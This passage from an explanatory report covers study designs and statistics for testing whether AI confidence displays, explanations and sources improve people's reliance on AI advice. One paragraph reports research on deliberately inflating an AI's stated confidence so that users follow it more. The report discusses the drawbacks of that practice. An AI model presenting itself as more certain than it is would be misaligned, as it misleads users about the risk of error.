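The choice greatly affects how many judgements the test needs. Suppose a document reduces acceptance of wrong answers from 70% to 30% among people who read it. If the document is on the page and everyone reads it, an evaluator needs about 20 judgements of wrong answers per group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If the document is behind a link and only one person in ten opens it, close to the rate in the citation experiment by Ding and colleagues, average acceptance falls only to 66%. Detecting that difference takes about 2,100 judgements per group.

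Putting the evidence on the page is a good way to test whether its content can help. The final test should use the real product's layout and record who opens each link and for how long. Comparing people who opened a link with people who didn't is not a fair test of the linked document, because people may open links when they already have doubts.

### Whether people should answer before seeing the advice

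In a one-step design, participants see the aid's answer together with the case. In a two-step design, they first answer alone, then see the aid's answer and can change their own. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used two or more steps, four used one, and some used both.

Having people answer once before seeing the AI's advice and again afterward lets an evaluator see who changed their answer. Measures such as relative AI reliance require this information. But answering first may also change how people treat the advice. Earlier research suggested that it made them more careful. Buçinca and colleagues found that answering first reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, and Fogliato and colleagues found that veterinary radiologists who answered first agreed with an AI less often.

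Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, found no evidence of that benefit. They asked people to imagine working in a university's student support office and to predict whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. An AI predicted the outcome for every student and was wrong about four. Of the 298 people who finished, 152 used the one-step design and 146 used the two-step design. About half of each group also saw the three facts about each student that best fitted the AI's prediction.

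The two-step design significantly increased over-reliance. The estimated odds of accepting a wrong prediction were about 1.6 times as high as in the one-step design, which would raise a 50% chance of accepting one to about 61%. Overall agreement with the AI also rose slightly, but not quite significantly.

This is good evidence that an initial answer doesn't always protect people, but weaker evidence that it generally does harm. Everyone saw the same four wrong predictions, so one or two unusual students could have strongly influenced the result. The researchers chose the errors at random in advance, participants received a flat £3, and the participants' decisions affected no real students. After both steps, participants were right 73% of the time, the same as the AI.

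The number of steps also changed how people responded to explanations. Average trust in the two-step design was 3.34 out of 5 with explanations and 3.20 without. In the one-step design it was 3.09 with and 3.25 without. Evaluators could therefore reach opposite conclusions about explanations depending on which design they tested. Spillner and colleagues recommend testing a display in the workflow where people will use it.

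An evaluator who doesn't ask for an initial answer can still estimate how often people switch. Berger and colleagues did so by comparing people who saw the AI's advice with a separate group who didn't. Suppose 60% of people without the aid disagree with its answer to a question, and only 30% of people with the aid do. The aid has then changed the minds of about half of those who would otherwise have disagreed, though this method can't show which individuals switched. Reverberi and colleagues instead had 21 endoscopists judge the same cases twice, at least two weeks apart, first without the aid's diagnosis and then with it.

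### Giving participants enough information

A test can also go wrong because participants don't know what a good decision would be. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that researchers can't call a decision biased unless a perfectly rational participant could have worked out a better one from the information provided. That participant would need to know the possible answers, how the researchers score them, and enough about the cases and the aid to estimate the chance of each outcome.

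In their example experiment, people use an AI's prediction to decide whether to book flights that might be delayed. Under one set of payoffs, booking pays $0.50 if the flight is on time and loses $1 if it is late. Not booking loses $0.50 if the flight is on time and pays $0.80 if it is late, so booking is worthwhile only if the chance of delay is below about 36%. Someone who doesn't know the payoffs might sensibly book whenever a delay is less than 50% likely, and the researchers would wrongly call this over-reliance on predictions that flights will be on time.

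Even when the payoffs are clear, participants need enough information to work out the best answer. In another version, they know that the AI is right 80% of the time and see its confidence for each flight. But they don't know how often flights are delayed, or whether the confidence figure depends on which answer the AI gave. An AI may be right about most flights with certain features yet usually wrong when it predicts a delay for them. Participants therefore can't calculate the chance of delay, so the experiment has no best answer to compare with theirs.

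Hullman and colleagues checked 39 studies that drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions with AI. Only ten gave participants enough information in at least one condition, and seven of those did so in every condition. Seven of the 39, which may include some of the same studies, used the same scoring rule to reward participants and to analyse their answers. The most common mistake in studies that gave enough information was to state the AI's general accuracy and then show cases on which its accuracy was different.

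If an evaluator oversamples errors so that 8 of 20 answers are wrong, telling participants that the aid is 95% accurate misleads them. Participants should learn how accurate the aid is on the test cases, what the payoffs are, and what the display means. Practice cases with feedback can teach them some of this.

One reasonable objection to telling participants how reliable an aid is would be that real users rarely know this. Hullman and colleagues accept that a test can withhold this information and still show that one display leads to better decisions than another. Such a test can't show that the people who did worse reasoned badly. Hullman and colleagues also advise simulating a rational participant before recruiting anyone. If even that participant would barely gain from the display, the evaluator needs different cases or a different display.

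### Questionnaires, behaviour and probability judgements

The most widely used trust questionnaire in automation research is by Jian and colleagues (2000). It has 12 statements, some positive and some negative, and people rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7. *How Do We Measure Trust in Visual Data Communication?* (Elhamdadi, Gaba and colleagues, 2022) reports that 179 papers had used it by 2019. The paper also describes an experiment by Gutzwiller and colleagues in which people's trust scores were higher when the positive statements came first.

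The questionnaire by Jian and colleagues was meant to produce a single score. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski and Brühlmann, 2024) tested it with 1,485 people who watched trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems, and found that separate scores for trust and distrust fitted the answers better than one score. Switching questionnaires may also change what the evaluator measures. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (Yamani, Long and colleagues, 2024) found that this questionnaire and one by Chancey and colleagues capture different things.

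Trust questionnaires predict behaviour poorly. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, the correlation between reported trust and how often people agreed with the AI was 0.25. If both measures follow a normal distribution, the more trusting of two participants would also agree with the AI more often in about 58% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed earlier research in *The relationship of trust and dependence* and called the average correlation across people "quite low".

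People's behaviour can also change while their reported trust stays the same. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, people depended more on automation as it became more reliable and less as it became less reliable, but their reported trust didn't change. However, *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites one study that found a strong relationship between trust and behaviour, along with others that found large differences between them.

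*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* suggests why higher trust may not improve decisions. Among the dermatologists it studied, trust explained 5.8% of the variation in reliance. Those with more trust were more likely to adopt correct advice but less likely to resist incorrect advice, so trust seems to have made them more willing to accept advice whatever its quality. (The paper reports that trust explained 24.1% of the variation in adopting correct advice, but its test statistic implies about 6%.)

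Behavioural measures have their own limits:

- **Agreement rate** is how often the user's final answer matches the aid's. It is easy to record, but it includes cases where the user would have given the same answer anyway.
- **Switching rate** is how often users adopt the aid's answer after first disagreeing with it. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues it was 34.7%, while the agreement rate was 73.3%.
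- **Weight of advice** is how far a user moves towards the aid's estimate, as a share of the distance between the two. If a journalist first estimates that a city's population fell by 20%, the aid says 10% and the journalist settles on 14%, the weight of advice is 6/10, or 0.6. It suits numerical answers and is undefined when the user and the aid agree from the start.

These measures show whether reliance was appropriate only if the evaluator calculates them separately for right and wrong answers. Noticing an error also does not always change behaviour. The experts in *EduPanel* agreed less with the planted errors than with correct ratings (2.73 versus 3.85 on average), but they revised only 21% of their own ratings after seeing an error and 17% after seeing a correct rating.

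In a probability judgement, users estimate how likely a particular answer is to be right. This estimate is on the same scale as reliability, unlike a trust score, so an evaluator can compare the estimate with reliability directly.

The evaluator can reward honest judgements with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 80% scores 0.04 if the answer is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. If they believe the probability is 80%, their expected score from saying so is 0.16. Saying 100% would raise it to 0.20 and saying 50% would raise it to 0.25, so overstating or understating their confidence worsens their expected score.

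Ventura and colleagues found that how they introduced the AI affected participants' judgements about individual cases more than their scores on a general trust questionnaire. Participants' ratings of their trust in a prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy were closely correlated (0.87 to 0.93), so one question about the chance that the prediction is right is probably enough. Answering that question may make people think harder, so an evaluator could ask it of only some participants and check whether their decisions differ from the others'.

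### Separating discrimination from willingness to accept

Signal detection theory, a method for studying how people pick out a signal from noise, turns acceptance rates into two measures. Let *H* be the share of right answers that users accept, and *F* the share of wrong answers that they accept:

*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −(z(*H*) + z(*F*)) / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes about 1.28 and 30% becomes about −0.52. Sensitivity, *d′*, measures how well users tell right answers from wrong ones, and it is zero when they accept both equally often. The criterion, *c*, measures how reluctant users are to accept an answer, and it is negative when they tend to accept and positive when they tend to reject.

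| Display | Right answers accepted (*H*) | Wrong answers accepted (*F*) | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% | 0 | −0.52 |
| Placebo | 90% | 90% | 0 | −1.28 |
| Informative | 90% | 30% | 1.81 | −0.38 |

The placebo display makes these users more willing to accept answers but leaves their discrimination at zero. The informative display raises discrimination to about 1.8.

Berger and colleagues applied these measures to ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions. When people initially disagreed with an AI, they adopted its answer an average of 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. Those averages imply a *d′* of about 0.43 and a *c* of about 0.63. People were only slightly better than chance at telling right advice from wrong, and they were reluctant to take either.

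A high *d′* does not prove that a display works, because it can come entirely from the user's own knowledge. The user in the earlier example never looked at the aid but still matched 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, which gives a *d′* of 1.68. The evaluator should therefore measure how much *d′* rises when the display is present, or calculate *d′* only for cases where the user first disagreed with the aid.

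The best value of *c* depends on the stakes and on the aid's reliability. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes over-reliance as a criterion that is too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one that is too strict. If all errors matter equally and *d′* is 1.81, the best *c* is about −0.77 for an aid that is right 80% of the time and about 0.22 for one that is right 40% of the time. Users of the informative display, whose *c* is −0.38, are a little too cautious with the better aid and too accepting of the worse one.

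### Scoring the test

1. For each participant and display, count the right and wrong answers that the participant accepted.
2. Calculate *H* and *F*. With few cases, a share is often exactly 0% or 100%, which makes z infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends adding one half to each count and one to each total. A participant who accepts none of eight wrong answers then has an *F* of 0.5/9, or 5.6%.
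3. Calculate *d′* and *c*, and compare the real display with both the placebo and the aid without a display. The analysis should allow for the fact that each person and each case contributes several judgements.
4. Estimate the number of correct decisions, or the total cost of errors, at the aid's real reliability. Report the time people took and the cases they left undecided alongside it.
5. Compare average probability judgements with the aid's accuracy for each kind of case.

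Before running the test, the evaluator should choose the smallest improvement worth detecting. For an 80% chance of detecting a change in acceptance of wrong answers from *F*₁ to *F*₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about this many judgements of wrong answers:

*n* = 7.85 × [*F*₁(1 − *F*₁) + *F*₂(1 − *F*₂)] / (*F*₁ − *F*₂)²

This assumes that judgements are independent, but some people accept nearly everything and others nearly nothing. If each person judges *m* wrong answers and the correlation between one person's judgements is *ρ*, the evaluator should multiply *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. The last column below assumes eight wrong answers per person and a correlation of 0.2.

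| Fall in acceptance of wrong answers | Independent judgements per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 30% | 91 | 28 |
| 50% to 40% | 385 | 116 |
| 50% to 45% | 1,562 | 469 |

*F* could fall simply because people have become more suspicious of everything. To show that people have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, the evaluator must also compare how often each group accepts right answers. If that rate stays at 80% while acceptance of wrong answers falls from 50% to 40%, the evaluator needs about 640 independent judgements of right answers and 640 of wrong answers per group to confirm that the gap between the two rates has widened.

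The test also needs a variety of wrong answers. If everyone judges the same four, as in the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, one unusual case makes up a quarter of the evidence on over-reliance, however many people take part. If each person instead sees eight from a pool of 40, one case makes up only a fortieth.

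## What displays of system confidence do to reliance

A confidence rating is one of the simplest evidence displays, because it adds only a number or phrase to each answer. It is meant to help users decide which answers to doubt. In most experiments people respond to it, but their decisions don't always improve.

### Why an overall record is not enough

Suppose an aid is right on 80 of every 100 questions, and Ana, working alone, is right on 75. If she knows only the aid's overall record, her best policy is to accept every answer, which gives 80 correct decisions.

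Now suppose the aid shows 95% confidence in half its answers and 65% in the other half, and both figures are accurate. Ana is right 75% of the time on each half, so she should accept the answers marked 95% and use her own judgement on the rest. She then makes 47.5 + 37.5 = 85 correct decisions out of 100. The aid is no more accurate than before, but she can now vary her trust from case to case.

An AI's overall record can also be wrong for the cases a user sees. Cohen and colleagues told the students in their puzzle experiment that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. The students' scores imply that it was right on only about half of the puzzles they saw, so a student who believed the record would have over-trusted the AI by about 25 percentage points.

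### Pilots with an icing aid

Some of the best evidence for confidence displays comes from a flight simulator study. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested a neural-network aid for detecting and handling in-flight icing, which can make an aircraft stall. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

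The pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. Price (2012), in *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, adds that the aid was right 70% of the time and that the display covered the current trial and the previous four. Pilots without the display made twice as many errors on the main task. They were also more likely to follow wrong advice, especially when their workload was high.

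This is stronger evidence than a trust rating because it shows a change in how the pilots flew. They were also experts who could try something else when the aid seemed doubtful. But the display combined current confidence with recent history, so the experiment can't show which of them helped.

It is also unclear how much attention the display required. An equipment failure occurred once per session, and every pilot in both groups missed it. McGuirl and Sarter took this as a sign that the display added no burden. Price objects that a task everyone fails can't reveal a difference between groups.

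### A control group that did almost as well

Price's doctoral dissertation at Clemson University tested confidence displays on a consumer decision. One hundred people aged 18 to 27 chose prescription drug plans from a table of 15, with 45 seconds for each choice. An aid suggested a plan, which they could accept, reject or compare with a short list of alternatives before deciding.

Eighty participants saw the aid's confidence as a number, a pie chart, a verbal category or a robot-like face. The other 20 saw no indication of confidence. The aid's confidence was always 25%, 50% or 75%. In one block of 30 choices, this confidence matched the aid's reliability. In the other block, the aid was right 67% of the time regardless of its confidence.

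| Block | Correct choices with a display | Correct choices without one |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence matched reliability | 71% | 69% |
| Confidence unrelated to reliability | 78% | 80% |

Price found no significant difference between any of the displays and the control group. Even without a display, participants checked or rejected more suggestions when the aid was less reliable. They could do this because the table contained everything they needed to test a suggestion. Price concludes that calculating system confidence may not be worth the expense where users can easily verify the aid's suggestions.

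The displays may still have had a small effect. Price scored each response from 1 for immediate rejection to 4 for immediate acceptance. In the block where confidence matched reliability, the average score was 1.05 points higher for suggestions at 75% than for those at 25% among people with a display, and about 0.75 points higher among people without one. A control group of 20 is too small to rule out a modest benefit.

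Price contrasts this result with a 2009 experiment by Spain and Bliss, in which people used an aid to look for targets in images. When the images were poor, participants tended to follow the aid if its confidence was high and to use their own judgement if it was low. They could not check the aid's answer by looking harder at the image, whereas someone choosing a drug plan could read the table.

### Why better-calibrated trust may not improve decisions

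*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) measured the effect on trust separately from the effect on decisions. The researchers asked 72 people to predict whether individuals in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each individual, such as age and occupation, and how often people with each characteristic earned that much. They designed the task so that people could do about as well as the AI.

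Some participants also saw a confidence score, worded as the number of times out of ten that the AI was right about similar individuals. The scores improved trust calibration, as people trusted the AI more when its confidence was higher, but they did not make the final predictions more accurate. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) attributes the lack of improvement in accuracy to people also struggling with the cases in which the AI had low confidence.

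Both results can be true because trust calibration depends only on the aid's reliability, while the accuracy of decisions also depends on what users can do without the aid. Suppose Ben is as accurate as Ana on average but struggles with the same questions as the aid.

| | Answers marked 95% | Answers marked 65% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid | 95% right | 65% right | 80% |
| Ana alone | 75% right | 75% right | 75% |
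| Ben alone | 90% right | 60% right | 75% |

Ben should put less trust in the answers marked 65% than in the others, but still accept them, because his own answers would be worse. If he replaced them with his own, his total would fall from 80 correct decisions to 77.5. His trust could therefore be perfectly calibrated without improving any of his decisions.

An evaluator can find out whether users resemble Ana or Ben by measuring their unaided accuracy at each level of system confidence. Some medical users may be more like Ana. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a study by Tschandl and colleagues in which AI assistance led to more accurate diagnoses when it included confidence information.

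### What language models leave out of their answers

A language model often answers in confident prose even when it assigns the answer a low probability. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of the information in that probability reaches users. For multiple-choice questions, they defined the model's internal confidence as the probability it assigned to its chosen option. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

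In experiments with 301 people, each participant read a model's explanations for 40 answers, without seeing its internal confidence, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers measured discrimination with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer receives a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

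| Model and questions | AUC of internal confidence | AUC of users' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Users also overestimated how often the models were right, perhaps partly because of how the questions were chosen. The researchers sampled questions across the range of the models' internal confidence, so the models answered only 50% to 63% correctly, and users may have expected the success rate they knew from ordinary use. This would not explain why users were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

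Steyvers and colleagues then varied the length and wording of the explanations. Users were more confident in answers with long explanations than short ones, and least confident when the model gave no reasons. The extra text did not help them judge the answers. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

Wording also strongly affected users' confidence, which was lowest when explanations began with "I am not sure", higher with "I am somewhat sure", and highest with "I am sure". When the researchers matched the wording to the model's internal confidence, users' estimates became better calibrated and users were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

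This last result is a simulation, in which the researchers kept only the judgements where the wording happened to fit the internal confidence. Nobody saw matched wording throughout. People who saw only matched wording might learn to rely on it more, or might stop reading the explanations.

Even with matched wording, participants did not answer more of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Like Ben, most had no specialist knowledge. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants were right 33% of the time when they overruled the model, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

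### When the confidence figure is wrong

A few confident errors can affect reliance long after the aid has returned to normal. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues showed this with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023). Participants saw 60 invented questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and a confidence percentage. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement and then learned the result.

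A control group saw informative confidence figures throughout. A second group saw ten questions with informative figures, then five wrong answers with confidence between 70% and 100%, then 45 more questions with informative figures. The average bet was 7 cents in the control group and 5 cents in the second group. The control group judged correctly 89% of the time, and the second group 78%.

In a third group, the five unusual answers were right but had only 10% to 40% confidence. This underconfidence lowered bets less than the confident errors did. After those answers, participants in this group earned about 4.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 for those who saw confident errors and 5.2 for the control group.

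Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confident errors. After question 40, people who had seen five errors could again use the confidence figures almost as well as people who had seen none, judging 90% of answers correctly compared with 92%. But they were still less willing to act on the figures, betting an average of 5.3 cents compared with 6.8. Confident errors in mathematics also lowered bets on trivia questions, and vice versa, but by less than on questions in the same subject.

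At least some of this apparent under-trust was reasonable, because users had just seen five confident answers fail and nothing on the screen showed that the fault had ended.

Fregosi and colleagues studied the effect of mixing accurate and misleading confidence labels. Their 184 participants first solved 20 logic puzzles alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI that was right on half of them. On eight puzzles the label matched the accuracy of the advice, with "high" beside a right answer or "low" beside a wrong one. On seven the labels were reversed, and on five the label was "medium".

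The advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points where the label fitted and by 2 points where it misled. Misleading labels made people more likely to accept wrong advice and especially more likely to reject right advice. An index of the second effect, which is above 1 when people reject right advice more often than they adopt it, was 0.54 with fitting labels and 6.29 with misleading ones.

Participants also rated the usefulness of the advice on a four-point scale. Ratings averaged 2.48 for advice labelled "high" confidence and 1.87 for advice labelled "low", but differed little between fitting labels (2.21) and misleading ones (2.09). An evaluator who relied on these ratings would learn more about the level of confidence displayed than about whether the labels fit.

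The 18-point gap in accuracy gains probably overstates what calibration could achieve in practice. The fitting labels were always right, whereas even a perfectly calibrated aid gets some high-confidence answers wrong. The puzzles also differed between conditions and everyone saw them in the same order, so some of the gap may reflect their difficulty. The experiment does show how readily people follow such labels, even though "high" and "low" correctly indicated whether the aid was right on only 8 of the session's 15 puzzles, barely better than chance.

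People can learn to correct for a misleading confidence figure if the error is consistent and they find out which answers were right. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to predict in each of 50 rounds whether an AI was right, using only its stated confidence. After each round, participants saw whether their prediction was correct.

| Confidence figures | Accuracy in the first 10 rounds | Accuracy in the last 10 rounds |
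|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so that higher meant less reliable | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people who saw inflated confidence figures did as well as those who saw standard ones. Reversed figures were harder to learn. Among people who saw them, 44% were right in at most 12 of the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

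The conditions were unusually favourable to learning. The figures were so informative that an ideal user could have been right 97% of the time, and users saw the results immediately. A journalist who hears about a mistake weeks later, or never, has little chance of learning to make the same correction.

Some researchers have argued for inflating confidence on purpose. Vodrahalli and colleagues reported in 2022 that making an AI look more confident than it was could improve people's decisions, because people don't take probabilities at face value. Dhuliawala and colleagues note that this work did not study effects over time. If users can learn to discount inflated figures, as Li and Steyvers found, the benefit may fade. Users who take the figures literally would also underestimate the risk of error.

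System confidence can also change how sure people are of themselves. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes an experiment in which people who had worked with a highly confident AI remained more confident in themselves when they no longer had it. An overconfident AI could therefore affect decisions that people make without it.

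### Percentages, words and highlighting

The format of a confidence display seems to matter less than whether the confidence is accurate. Price's four formats produced no significant differences in trust, accuracy or decision time. In a separate test of reading speed, 29 people identified the confidence level in 1.12 seconds from a number, 1.03 from a number with a bar, and 1.52 from colour alone. The delay of up to half a second with colour could matter to a pilot but would hardly affect a journalist.

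Percentages are easy to check against the aid's record, but they can look more exact than they are. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a language model in situations where it should have been uncertain. The model expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it used words and in 80% when it gave a number. This result comes from one model, but it shows that a percentage is not necessarily based on a better estimate than a phrase is.

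Verbal hedges such as "I am not sure" suit conversation, but people interpret some of them very differently. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), people broadly agree on what "likely" and "very unlikely" mean, but some take "possible" to mean a chance close to zero and others a chance of nearly 50%.

A hedge may also provide little information about the answer. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that expressions of doubt may reflect the style a model learned in training. If a model hedges every answer, its users have a reason to accept fewer of them but no help in choosing which to accept. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes research in which hedging lowered people's confidence and acceptance without improving their accuracy.

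Highlighting can show which parts of an answer are uncertain. If an answer makes nine well-supported statements and one weak one, a single figure of 90% won't identify the weak one, but a coloured mark could. It is still unclear whether this improves reliance. Li and Aral found that marking uncertain passages lowered trust, but they did not test people's decisions.

### When a confidence figure is worth showing

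The benefit of a confidence figure depends on what users do when it is low. Let *q* be the share of answers with low confidence, *r* the aid's accuracy on those answers, and *h* the accuracy users achieve when they don't simply accept them. Compared with accepting everything, the gain in correct decisions is:

*q*(*h* − *r*)

For Ana, this is 0.5 × (75% − 65%), or 5 more correct decisions per 100. For Ben, it is 0.5 × (60% − 65%), or 2.5 fewer. But *h* can also be a person's accuracy with outside help. If Ben could get 95% of these questions right by consulting a source or a colleague, he would gain 15 correct decisions per 100.

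Ben can also use the figure to choose which answers to check. If he has time to check only 50 of every 100, checking the 50 marked 65% will expose 17.5 of the aid's 20 errors on average, while checking 50 at random will expose 10. A confidence figure can therefore help people who know less than the aid, if they have some way to check its answers.

A confidence figure helps little if users can easily verify every answer, as in Price's experiment, or if they have to accept whatever the aid gives them. It is harmful if it is high for answers that are often wrong and users cannot find that out. Developers should correct a consistent error in the figure themselves instead of leaving users to learn it. If answers marked 90% are right only 72% of the time, the display should show 72%, and the developers should recheck that figure whenever they update the aid.

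When an aid's confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones at all, its record on the relevant type of question is more useful. A journalist who reads that the aid is right on about 60% of claims about causes knows to check such a claim, even without a confidence figure for that answer.

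## What explanations, sources and documents do to reliance

A confidence figure can only warn users that an answer may be wrong, while explanations, sources and documents can give them a way to find out. In experiments, these additions have often led people to accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones. The displays that did better usually gave people something they could check.

### Describing the situation or giving an instruction

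Sarter and Schroeder (2001) ran a related experiment on in-flight icing a few years before McGuirl and Sarter tested confidence displays on pilots. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine had no aid, nine had a display of the aircraft's icing status, and nine had a display of commands for dealing with the ice.

Pilots with either display handled the ice better than pilots without one when the aid was accurate, and worse when it was inaccurate. Inaccurate information did the most harm when it came as a command and when the icing condition was unfamiliar.

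Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the safer choice unless the aid is perfectly reliable. One possible reason is that pilots who see only the aircraft's status still have to decide what to do, which gives them a chance to notice if the information doesn't fit how the aircraft is flying. The size of the advantage is uncertain because each group had nine pilots.

Designers of a fact-checking aid face a similar choice. They can display the verdict "false", which resembles a command, or a table showing that a city's population fell by 11%, which describes the situation. A journalist can compare the table with the claim and reach their own conclusion.

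### Explanations that persuade

Many early experiments found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its answers. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) questioned this evidence in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* because in nearly all of these experiments, the AI was more accurate alone than people were with its help. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people scored 51.1% alone and 74.6% with the AI, which scored 87.0% by itself. Anything that made people agree with such an AI more often would have raised their scores.

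Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered LSAT questions. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and a confidence figure, and some also saw an explanation. The explanation was highlighted words or phrases for reviews, and a written argument of at most two sentences for LSAT questions.

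Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time with the confidence figure alone and 88% of the time when words were also highlighted. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong.

Book reviews were an exception, because explanations improved accuracy by about 5% on the cases the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot those errors on their own and so learned to rely on the AI less.

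They also tried a display that highlighted evidence for both the AI's answer and the opposite one when the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve; doubting an answer helps only if the person can find a better one.

The LSAT result seems to conflict with the experiment by Cohen and colleagues, in which written explanations made students far more accurate. But the two studies used different comparisons and different kinds of explanation. Bansal and colleagues tested what explanations add to a confidence figure, and one of them wrote the arguments for right and wrong answers in the same concise style, which left readers few clues to the AI's mistakes. An AI's own reasoning may contain flaws that an attentive reader can catch.

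### The verifiability argument

If explanations help only by making answers easier to verify, as Fok and Weld argue, their value depends on how much effort they save. Let *s* be the time a person needs to solve a problem alone, *k* the time they need to check the AI's answer with the help of the display, and *r* the AI's reliability. Someone who checks every answer, and solves the problem only when the check fails, spends an average of:

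*k* + (1 − *r*)*s*

This is less than *s* whenever *k* < *rs*. If a maze takes 60 seconds to solve and a highlighted path takes 10 seconds to trace, the display saves time as long as the AI is right more than one time in six. If the only way to check an answer is to solve the whole problem, *k* equals *s* and the display saves no time.

The formula assumes that checking an explanation shows whether the AI's answer is right, but many explanations don't allow this. In an example from Fok and Weld, an AI labels a film review positive and highlights its opening praise for the special effects, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. The highlights may accurately show what influenced the AI, but a reader has to read the rest of the review to discover the mistake. By contrast, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia stating that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm is enough to confirm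 an answer about his birthplace.

Explanations of an AI's reasoning can mislead in two ways. An AI can give a credible reason for a wrong answer, as with the film review. It can also give a bad reason for a right answer. A careful user may then reject the answer, and even one who doesn't will have to solve the problem from scratch. Fok and Weld therefore think that, for a single decision, it matters little whether an explanation describes how the AI actually reached its answer.

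They support the argument by sorting 29 tasks from published experiments according to whether the explanations allowed verification.

| Did the explanation allow verification? | Tasks | People with the AI beat both people alone and the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| No | 24 | 3 |
| Yes | 5 | 5 |

In the three exceptions in the first row, people beat both even when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanations may have added nothing.

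The pattern fits the theory, but Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed verification after the results were public. The two groups of tasks also differ in other ways. People can check the answer to a maze or trivia question on the spot, but not whether a defendant will reoffend next year. A stronger test would vary the evidence while keeping the questions the same.

### Explanations and sources beside a chatbot's answers

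Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran such a test with 308 people. Each participant answered eight two-choice factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An AI called Theta also answered each question, and half of its answers were wrong. Its answer appeared alone, with a one-paragraph explanation, with links to three sources, or with both. Each participant saw each of these four formats once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

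The researchers took the explanations from ChatGPT and the sources from the AI search engine Perplexity. All the sources were real and relevant, and they tended to be accurate. Participants could open them but agreed not to search the web themselves.

The last three columns below are calculated from the acceptance rates that Kim and colleagues report. A higher *d′* means better discrimination, and a more negative *c* means greater readiness to accept. The final column assumes that people would behave the same way with an AI that was right 80% of the time.

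| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *d′* | *c* | Correct decisions per 100, AI right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 | 58 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 | 66 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 | 65 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 | 69 |

When people saw no evidence, they accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible.

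The explanations mainly made people more likely to accept Theta's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. Responses with an explanation but no sources received nearly the same average rating when the answer was right (5.52) as when it was wrong (5.51).

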